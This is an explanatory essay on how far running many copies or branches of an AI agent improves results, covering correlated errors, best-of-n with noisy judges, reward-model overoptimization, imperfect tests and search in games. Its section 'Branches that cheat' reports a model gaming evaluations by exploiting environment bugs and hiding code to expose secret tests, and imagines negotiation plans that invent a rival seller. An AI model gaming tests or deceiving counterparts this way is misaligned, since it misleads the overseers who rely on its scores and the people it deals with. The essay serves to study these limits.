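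Even different models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

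Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same ranking, 75% would have got none. A thousand branches of one agent won't behave as identically as firms sharing one ranking, but they have more in common than 20 firms with different models.

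Training the same model twice adds little independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from the same base model by the same method, with different random starting points. Adding the second judge increased the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11. Forked copies don't have even this separate training, though copies that write plans may differ more than copies that score answers.

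For some tasks, a second model may help more than further copies of the first. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks in repairing security flaws. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon solved 198, 197 and 193 tasks at least once, and together they solved 226. However, the three models had twelve attempts at each task in total, and one model might have solved some of the extra tasks with eight more attempts. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the leading agents, solving 138 tasks on all four attempts, so it gained the least from retries. The leading agents were within three points of one another after one attempt, but after four attempts GPT-6 Astra had solved 182 tasks, fewer than the other three models.

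Mixing models doesn't always help. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), independent attempts by a mixture of models covered fewer problems than the same number by its main model, GPT OSS 120B, alone. When the mixture produced its answers in sequence, it mostly did better than GPT OSS 120B's independent attempts. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models that differ usefully. They measured how much two models' outputs have in common by how well a compression program shrinks them together. Across 38 models, pairs with less in common failed together less often, even after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning.

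### Repeated attempts at open problems

Unsolved mathematics problems are a harder test, and guessing is of little use on them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

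Of the five models in the first run, only GPT-6 Astra solved anything, and it solved two problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also describe further attempts by the same model, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all the attempts, it solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
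| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The chances of success clearly differ from problem to problem, as in the explanation by Schaeffer and colleagues. Problems 74 and 126 did not need repeated attempts. For 548 and 571, a single attempt would probably have missed a solution that the model could find. The other 56 had about three attempts each, which is too few to say much about any one of them. If a problem had a 20% chance of success per attempt, three attempts would all fail about half the time. But if all 56 had the same chance, 172 failures in a row would suggest that this chance was below about 2%.

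The copies sometimes solved the same problem in different ways. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three. The two disproofs of problem 1 seem to be essentially the same.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original benchmark run. Including failed attempts, the first two solutions therefore cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each. Repetition doesn't fully explain those three solutions, because the extra attempts also had larger budgets. The original run had also solved Problem 1, but at a cost of $405. A pricing error had let that attempt exceed the spending limit, so the solution didn't count towards the score.

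Many of the 56 may be too hard for this model, but some have since been solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page last updated on 29 October, people and AI systems had by then solved 17 of the 68 problems, so at least five of the 56 must be among them. Many of the solutions came at once, in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced successes of this kind "a numerator without a denominator". Unless such a release also gives the number of failed attempts, it can't show how well repetition works.

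### What the next branch costs

The cost per solved problem rose similarly in the older software results. Each attempt by the DeepSeek model cost Brown and colleagues about 0.7 cents. The first attempt at all 300 problems solved about 48, at roughly 5 cents per solved problem. The next four attempts at each problem solved another 41 for about 21 cents apiece, and the 245 after that solved 79 more for nearly $7 apiece.

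Whether this is worth the money depends on the alternatives and on the value of a solution. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more problems than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. $7 is still very little for a working repair. A company that would gain £200,000 from buying the haulage firm could sensibly pay up to £2,000 for preparation that raises its chance of succeeding by one percentage point.

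The operator could also spend the same computation on one longer attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared these options for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. One option was a single run with the whole budget, and the other was ten separate runs with a tenth of it each. At the largest budgets, the average coverage was:

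| Test | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Ten runs did much better than one on the last two tests, where the model only has to write an answer. The gain was small on the other three, where it has to work through a problem with tools. In mathematics the gain was negligible, since 2.8 points on a set of 12 problems is about a third of a problem. In all five tests, a run counted as successful if any answer it submitted was right, so even the single run could try more than once.

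Ten short runs outperform one long run only when each short run has enough computation to finish the task. On the medical conversations, this took a total of about 23,000 tokens, while on software repair it took 23 million or more. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and in mathematics the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

Writing a plan for a half-hour call is more like answering a question than repairing a large program, so the haulage company might do well with many short branches. But if the agent first has to go through ten years of accounts, a tenth of the budget may not be enough to finish them.

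### Work that has to happen in order

More computers can shorten a job only where its parts can go on at the same time. Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds, puts a number on this. If a fraction f of the work can be split among n processors, the job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose one copy of the agent takes ten hours to prepare for the call. It spends one hour reading the accounts, which has to come first, and nine hours drafting and comparing plans, which copies can share, so f is 0.9. Ten copies finish in 1.9 hours, about five times as fast. A thousand copies need just over an hour, and no number of copies can finish in less than the hour of reading. If half the work had to happen in order, adding copies could at most double the speed.

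Having every copy attempt the whole task can also save some time, because the operator can stop as soon as one succeeds. GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 took between 5 and 19 hours, averaging about 11. Starting all six together would have produced a disproof after 5 hours, roughly twice as fast as the average run, but would have used up to six times the computation. Even the fastest run had to go through its steps in order, because each step depended on the result of the one before.

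Sotala also gives a reply to Amdahl's law from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who pointed out that people with more processors often take on a larger problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. The part that has to be done in order stays about the same size, while the part that can be shared grows. If the haulage company has ten hours before the call, a thousand copies can spend one hour on the accounts and the remaining nine doing 9,000 hours of planning. They can't hurry a bank that needs until the afternoon to decide on the loan, but they can have plans ready for either answer.

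## Choosing the best branch with an imperfect judge

The third premise is that the agent can tell which branch is best before it acts. In best-of-n, the judge scores n complete candidates, and the operator keeps the one with the highest score.

With a perfect judge, the gain depends on how much the candidates vary. Suppose the quality of the haulage company's plans follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, so that about two-thirds of the plans lie within one standard deviation of the average. The best of 10 plans is about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. The best of 100 is about 2.5 better, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Going from 1,000 plans to 10,000 takes ten times the computation and adds only about 0.6 standard deviations.

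In the earlier example, the plans succeeded 30% of the time on average and the best succeeded 55% of the time. If there were 1,000 plans, the standard deviation of their success rates is about 7.7 percentage points, and the best of 10 would succeed about 42% of the time.

### Scores that are partly noise

Real judges make errors. A simple measure of how good a judge is is the correlation between its scores and the true quality of the plans, written ρ. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose scores have nothing to do with quality. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, a plan whose score is z standard deviations above the average score has a true quality that is, on average, ρz standard deviations above the average quality. Picking the highest score therefore gives:

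expected gain = ρ × expected gain with a perfect judge

With ρ = 0.5, the plan chosen from 10,000 is about 1.9 standard deviations better than average. A perfect judge would get the same gain from 23 plans. Improving the judge can therefore help much more than adding branches. With 1,000 plans, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as producing another 9,000 plans.

### Why the winning score is too high

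A noisy judge also tends to make the company overestimate its chosen plan. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high on average, even if no single estimate is biased. An option can come first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, and the winner has usually benefited from some error.

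If three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option can expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. It is 0.54 when they are one unit apart, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original paper gave 0.22. At three units apart, it is 0.07. Copies of one agent tend to write similar plans, so the expected disappointment from forking is closer to the high end of this range.

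Adding branches makes the overestimate larger. Suppose the haulage company's judge estimates each plan's chance of success, with errors that have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. This corresponds to ρ = 0.5. On average, the company would get:

| Plans | Chance with a perfect judge | Chance with the noisy judge | Noisy judge's estimate for its winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 36% | 54% |
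| 100 | 49% | 40% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 42% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 45% | 89% |

After comparing 1,000 plans, the agent would join the call with an estimate that its plan has an 80% chance of getting a deal, when the real chance is 42%. The plan is better than average, but the overestimate could still lead the company to make a bad decision. If the company could instead approach another owner with a 60% chance of a deal, it should do so, but it would go ahead with the call because it expects an 80% chance there. The agent might also stick to its plan for too long once the owner starts to resist.

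Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The adjustment moves each estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the estimates are noisier. In this example, only a quarter of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between plans (ρ² = 0.25). The winner's estimate is 50 percentage points above the average of 30%, so the company should keep a quarter of that lead, which gives 42.5%.

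To do this, the company has to know how noisy its judge is. Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of the later paper's co-authors. Such methods treat the options as a group and use data from all of them to decide how far to adjust each one.

If every estimate shrinks in the same proportion, the same plan still ranks first, and only the company's confidence changes. But the choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. The estimate for a plan unlike anything in the records of past deals should shrink more than a conventional plan's.

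### Rare errors that take over

In the calculations so far, extra branches always help a little, because normally distributed errors are rarely enormous. Other kinds of error can wipe out the gain.

Suppose a judge scores plans perfectly, except that one plan in a thousand triggers a fault and gets a huge score whatever its quality. The chance that at least one plan triggers the fault is 1% among 10 plans and 63% among 1,000. The chosen plan would succeed about 42% of the time with 10 plans, 47% with 100, 39% with 1,000 and 30% with 10,000, which is no better than picking a plan at random. Anyone who tried this judge on a few dozen plans would probably think it was flawless.

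Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat each candidate's score as its true quality plus an independent error, and study the average quality of candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and quality has a much lighter one, the average quality of the candidates above the threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, because nearly all extreme scores come from large errors. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

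Kwa and colleagues tested two judges, and neither looked heavy-tailed. Both were reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. One model's scores on chatbot answers were roughly normally distributed, and a deliberate search for text it would overrate found only modest increases in score. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues add that real errors are probably not independent of quality, and that future judges may have heavier tails.

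### Selecting too hard

An earlier experiment at OpenAI had already shown that stronger selection can make the chosen answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters, because asking people would have cost too much. Its scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these as judges for best-of-n. As n grew, the true score of the winning answers rose, levelled off and then fell. The results fitted a short formula:

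true gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the judge. The gain is greatest when d = α/(2β) and falls after that. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For best-of-n, the decline is gentle because d grows slowly, from about 1.2 for 10 candidates to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. If a judge's peak came at 1,000 candidates, the formula implies that about 91% of the peak gain would remain at 60,000, so the main loss from overshooting would be wasted computation. Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed noise can't explain even a gentle decline, since with such noise a higher score always means higher expected quality. Their judges must have made errors of some other kind, and selecting for high scores favored the candidates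 whose scores those errors inflated.

Larger judges and more training data both improved the results. How far can more data take a judge? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that even the best possible use of M comparisons between answers can't raise quality by more than about:

σ√(2 ln(2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to the task at hand. This has the same form as the gain from best-of-n with a perfect judge, which for large n approaches σ√(2 ln n). It grows just as slowly. If all the comparisons are relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by less than half.

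They then repeated the OpenAI experiment with newer models, varying the number of comparisons over that range and picking from up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain did closely follow the square root of the logarithm, although for the smallest judge a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The theory also suggests the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. A company with records of 50 similar deals may therefore have enough evidence to choose among dozens of plans, but it has little basis for choosing among 10,000.

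In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask when another selection method would do better than best-of-N. They measure a judge by its average squared error on the answers the model normally produces. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge with an average squared error of only 0.01 could be perfect on 99% of answers and completely wrong about the other 1%. With that much error, if the model produces the best answer only 1% of the time, there are cases in which every selection method falls at least 0.25 short of it.

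Best-of-n can do as well as any method when n is well chosen and no answer worth choosing is very rare. But Huang and colleagues prove that it gets worse once n passes some value. Their alternative is deliberately pessimistic about high scores and doesn't always submit the highest-scoring answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as they added candidates, while the pessimistic method kept its gains. An operator who doesn't know the right n could use the pessimistic method to guard against setting it too high. However, the method can't supply information that the judge lacks, and it is subject to the same limit as every other method.

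### Tests that accept wrong answers

Many judges only accept or reject a candidate. The best of these are proof checkers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call them oracle verifiers, because a proof that passes is certain to be correct. A checker may run out of time on a correct proof, but the operator can then generate more proofs until one passes. This is why repeated attempts work so well in formal mathematics.

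Software tests are less reliable. In one task, a function had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Suppose a test accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, and the operator submits the first solution that passes. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, 1,000 attempts will contain about 100 correct solutions and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. Only 100 of the 145 solutions that pass are correct, or 69%, and further attempts won't change that proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for n attempts:

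success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

where a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. As n grows, the second part approaches 1 and success approaches a/s. For the three levels of difficulty used earlier, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Coverage with 1,000 attempts | Success with the 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 69% |
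| 1% | almost 100% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 2% |

An imperfect judge loses more of the gain from repeated attempts when the task is harder. A test that accepts one in 20 wrong solutions is quite useful when correct solutions are common, but if only one solution in 1,000 is correct, nearly everything that passes is wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this on short programming tasks, using the original tests as the judge and a much larger set of tests as the truth. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the solutions that passed the original tests were faulty. The researchers also added a penalty for faulty solutions. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they compared. When the penalty was small, some models could usefully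 make many more attempts. Later attempts are riskier because easy tasks soon produce a solution that passes, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing solution is more likely to be faulty.

Iyengar found what looks like the opposite pattern, with tests accepting a larger share of the wrong solutions written by stronger models. The share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to spot. For example, if the weak model is right 10% of the time, about 12% of its accepted solutions are wrong. If the strong model is right 90% of the time, only about 3% are. Even so, an operator who upgrades the agent and keeps the old tests will catch a smaller share of the new agent's mistakes.

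### How much better judges recover

One remedy for a weak judge is to build a better one, which has worked fairly well for software repairs. In *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, Brown (2025) had a model write tests, compared the candidate repairs on those tests, and then had a model choose a winner. With ten candidates per problem, this recovered slightly more than half of the gap between the success rate of a single attempt and the share of problems that at least one of the ten attempts solved.

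Without tests, the simplest option is to submit the most common answer. Iyengar reports that a small Llama model scored about 43% this way on a set of mathematics problems, although at least one of its attempts was correct on 98% of them. The method works poorly on hard problems because the correct answer may be very rare. Brown found problems that a model solved only about once in 10,000 attempts.

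Another option is to ask several judges and go with the majority. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges. On difficult science questions, using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 candidates. On mathematics problems, it made almost no difference. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong mathematical answers, so extra votes mostly confirmed the same mistakes.

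Weaver, a system that combines many judges into one weighted score, had equally mixed results. Its top-scoring answer was right on 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the language-model judges. But it was right on only about 43% of the science questions, which was worse than asking a single judge once.

An agent that makes only one attempt at a problem can do better without a judge. On a set of real software problems, an agent's single attempt was correct 32.5% of the time. When a language model had to approve the repair first, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt to submit. A strict judge became useful when the agent made more attempts per problem.

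Iyengar's own solution is to run a trial on problems with known answers, measure how the agent and the judge behave, and use the results to divide the budget between attempts and judging. On new problems, the division chosen this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best one. Better judges can therefore restore a good part of the gain, but only if someone can identify them, which requires a supply of similar tasks with known answers.

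### Branches that cheat

The errors described so far are accidents, but an agent can also look for weaknesses in its judge. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same basic set-up.

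The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but the other results show how capable the model would have seemed to a judge that looked only at the final score.

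Choosing the best of n forked branches, which METR wasn't doing, would make the problem worse. Suppose 2% of branches cheat and get full marks, while honest branches always fall just short. The chance that the operator ends up with a cheating branch is 2% with one branch, 18% with 10, 87% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. The agent is no more likely to cheat on any given branch, but the operator picks the highest score, so they will choose a cheating branch whenever there is one.

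The same could happen in the negotiation. If the judge scores plans only on the likely price, the highest score may go to one in which the agent invents a rival seller or hides planned redundancies. After comparing a thousand plans, the company could end up with one like this even if it would never have asked for it. It can tell the judge to reject lies, but the judge would then have to recognise even the cleverest lie among the thousand plans.

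### Judging a strategy

The company can check parts of its plan quite reliably. Software can confirm that the offer stays under £2 million and that the payments add up, and a lawyer can read the draft contract. Rejecting plans that fail these checks is useful, and more branches make it more likely that some plans pass them all. But the company has no similarly reliable check for whether the owner will say yes, so it has to predict how that particular person will react.

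A second copy of the agent is a convenient judge, but it is likely to share the agent's beliefs. In the earlier example, every plan depended on the agent's conclusion that the owner wanted to retire, which might have been false. A judge that accepted that conclusion would give such a plan a 50% chance of success when the real chance is 30%. Because the same error affects every plan, comparing more of them won't reveal it. A judge with different evidence, such as someone who has dealt with the owner before, might notice the problem after reading one plan.

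The company also won't learn much about its judge from the result of a single call, because even a plan with a true 80% chance of success ends in refusal one time in five. If an agent made ten similar calls, expecting an 80% chance each time but really having 42%, it would typically close about four deals. With a true chance of 80%, it would close four or fewer less than 1% of the time, so the company would have good reason to distrust the estimates. Branwen argued that planning needs this kind of outside measure, and a firm that buys many small companies could build one up over the years. A company that wants this one haulage firm has to choose its plan before it has any such record.

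## Branching at every step, and what search achieved against human players

The judge scores only complete plans in best-of-n, but in search it also scores partial ones. The agent can therefore branch at an intermediate step, extend the promising branches and abandon the rest. Computers have used search to beat some of the best human players of chess, Go and poker, and people who expect a large advantage from forking are often thinking of those victories.

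### Ten steps that each work half the time

In the ten-step repair described earlier, where each step works half the time, snapshots cut the average number of tries from 2,046 to 20. To see where the larger figure comes from, let Eₙ be the average number of tries the agent needs to get through n steps if every failure sends it back to the beginning. It needs Eₙ₋₁ tries to get through the steps before the nth, and then one more for the nth step itself. Half the time that last try fails and the agent has to start again, so on average it goes through all this twice:

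Eₙ = 2(Eₙ₋₁ + 1)

Without snapshots, a one-step repair takes 2 tries on average, a two-step repair takes 6 and a three-step repair takes 14, so each extra step more than doubles the total. With snapshots, each extra step adds only two tries. A 20-step repair takes about 2.1 million tries without snapshots and 40 with them.

Best-of-n does badly here. Only one complete plan in 1,024 gets all ten steps right, so a thousand plans have a 62% chance of including a correct one.

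Search needs a state that the agent can restore and a judge that can score an unfinished plan. The judge doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a plan has ten steps, one bad step ruins it, and the judge accepts every good step and 5% of bad ones. About 95% of the steps it accepts are good, so all ten are good 61% of the time. If a judge with the same error rate scored only complete plans, only 2% of the plans it accepted would be correct, because correct plans are so rare.

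But unfinished plans are usually harder to judge than finished ones. For example, a programmer may not be able to test half a program because it may not run. If the judge accepts 20% of bad steps, the chance that all ten steps are good falls to 16%.

### How a tree search works

Most plans offer several options at each step, and the possible sequences form a tree that branches from the present situation. A search expands the tree by listing some possible next steps, evaluates the situations they lead to, extends the best of them and discards the others. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 complete plans. If the agent keeps only the two best partial plans after each step, it evaluates just 57 situations.

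Discarding branches that look weak is risky because a good plan may begin with a step that looks bad, such as giving up a queen to force checkmate. Monte Carlo tree search, which most of the game programs below use, explores weak branches less often but doesn't remove them. On each pass, called a visit, the program walks down the tree to a situation it hasn't examined yet, favoring branches that have scored well but also trying some it has rarely visited. It then scores the new situation and updates the averages of all the branches above it, so a branch that looked poor at first can recover if later visits go well.

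AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, combines this search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. It learns by playing against itself. The search finds better moves than the network would suggest alone, and training then adjusts the network towards those moves, so the next search starts with better suggestions and more accurate estimates.

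### Practising for a single problem

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. Its program, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, the language used for the Erdős problems. Each step in a proof is a short command that changes what remains to be proved. AlphaProof can save an unfinished proof and return to exactly that state, so it has the snapshots that search requires.

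AlphaProof judges partial proofs with a network that estimates how many more steps a proof will need. When a step splits the problem into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove them all, and the estimate is based on the part that needs the most steps. A bad estimate wastes computation but can't let a false proof through, because Lean checks the finished proof.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also practises. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and tries to prove them. Lean checks the attempts, and training adjusts the network's weights before and between attempts at the original problem. This goes beyond forking, since copies of an agent normally share weights that stay the same. Hubert and colleagues report these success rates, with time measured on a single one of Google's AI chips:

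| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Undergraduate competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of practice | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days of practice | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added about 11 percentage points. Practice added about 15 more, but took up to 1,000 times as much computation as the longer search. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better practice is than a search that uses the same amount of computation. The benefit also depended on the subject. After practice, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad problems in number theory, but only 20% of those in combinatorics.

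At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems it attempted, after two to three days of practice on each. One of the three was a problem that only five human contestants solved. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model first suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. With another program's solution to the geometry problem, the total came to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

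A company could copy this method by having its agent practise on a hundred simulated owners of haulage firms, some keen to retire and others worried about their drivers. However, Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs for every variant, whereas the company would learn only how its simulated owners respond.

### Games with exact rules

Board games are nearly ideal for rehearsing plans. The rules determine exactly what follows from each move, so a program can copy the position, try a move and go back. The rules also settle who won. The program needs little information about its opponent, because in chess or Go a plan that wins against the best possible replies also wins against all the others.

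Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much additional computation helps under these conditions. He trained about 200 networks using AlphaZero's method to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Over most of the range he tested, an agent trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time.

Jones notes that a simple game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 and the other 100, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. A player with a thousand times as many draws as its opponent would win 99.9% of the time. The game is equivalent to best-of-n with a perfect judge, and a player who couldn't tell which of its numbers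 was highest would lose much of the advantage of extra draws. Perhaps each Hex agent has a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its computation, and the agent with the better pick wins, though Jones says that for now the match may be a coincidence.

Training can also replace search. On the largest board, ten times as much training let an agent play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. The saving stops once the agent examines only one position per move. Extra search helps a fully trained network a great deal at first, but the benefit then levels off. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

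Harder games quickly offset these gains. Each time Jones enlarged the board by one row and one column, reaching perfect play took about seven times as much training computation.

### Hidden cards and private promises

In poker, neither player can see the other's cards, so a good plan has to mix choices in the right proportions. Suppose a player bets £100 when there is already £100 in the pot. Her opponent has to pay £100 for a chance to win £200. If a third of her bets are bluffs, he wins £200 a third of the time and loses £100 two-thirds of the time, so on average he gains nothing by calling. If she always bluffed, he would always call, and if she never did, he would always fold. An agent that always commits to its highest-scoring branch is predictable in the same way.

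Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, worked out such mixtures for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It played against itself repeatedly and shifted towards the actions that would have done better. During a hand, it searched again from the current point for a more detailed plan. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. Overnight during the match, Libratus worked out responses to bets the professionals had made that its original plan had not covered.

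Diplomacy adds conversation between players. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, negotiating in private and then revealing their moves simultaneously. A program needs allies, so it can't succeed by preparing for the worst from everyone. If it practises only against copies of itself, it may also settle on habits that no human player shares.

Cicero, which researchers at Meta described in *Science* in 2022, therefore started from a model of human play, trained on records of real games. It predicted what the other players would do, partly from their messages, and searched for moves that did well against those predictions without straying too far from human habits. It played 40 games anonymously in an online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

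Cicero is the closest of these cases to the haulage negotiation, because its success depended on predicting people and talking to them. But it had records of thousands of earlier games with the same rules, and those rules determined the effect of every move on the map. Its human opponents also seem to have thought it was a person.

### Starting a piece down

A win alone doesn't show how large a program's advantage is. Chess players have long measured this by giving odds, meaning that the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, has recently played many such games against grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess.

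In March 2024, Leela started without a knight and lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara, according to the Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. It was using a network trained for ordinary chess. The developers then trained one especially for games that begin at a disadvantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) gives the result of an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes one against Awonder Liang. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) adds results for games without a rook, which is a larger handicap. Together with the match against Joel Benjamin that VnExpress covers, the results are:

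| Missing piece | Human opponents | Time for the human | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| Knight | Liang | Various fast games | 6, 7, 1 |
| Knight | Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 1, 5, 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | 17 club players and masters | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

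Even Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost 14–2 to Leela when it started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs programs like Leela on his home computers, reports these scores in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

Leela wins by making the position so complicated that the human eventually makes a mistake. In the Jerusalem tournament, no one who had an extra rook won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with 92%. One serious human error and a few smaller ones are usually enough for Leela to win, so it doesn't need a brilliant plan at the start. A half-hour call gives a person far fewer chances to make such errors than a long chess game does.

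The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, when the engine starts without a rook, people play about 600 rating points better with 90 minutes than with three. In ordinary games, a player rated 600 points higher would get about 97% of the possible score. With 90 minutes, the project estimates that a human would need a rating of about 2400, the level of an international master, to break even against the engine without a rook. If the engine is missing only a knight, the human would need about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster.

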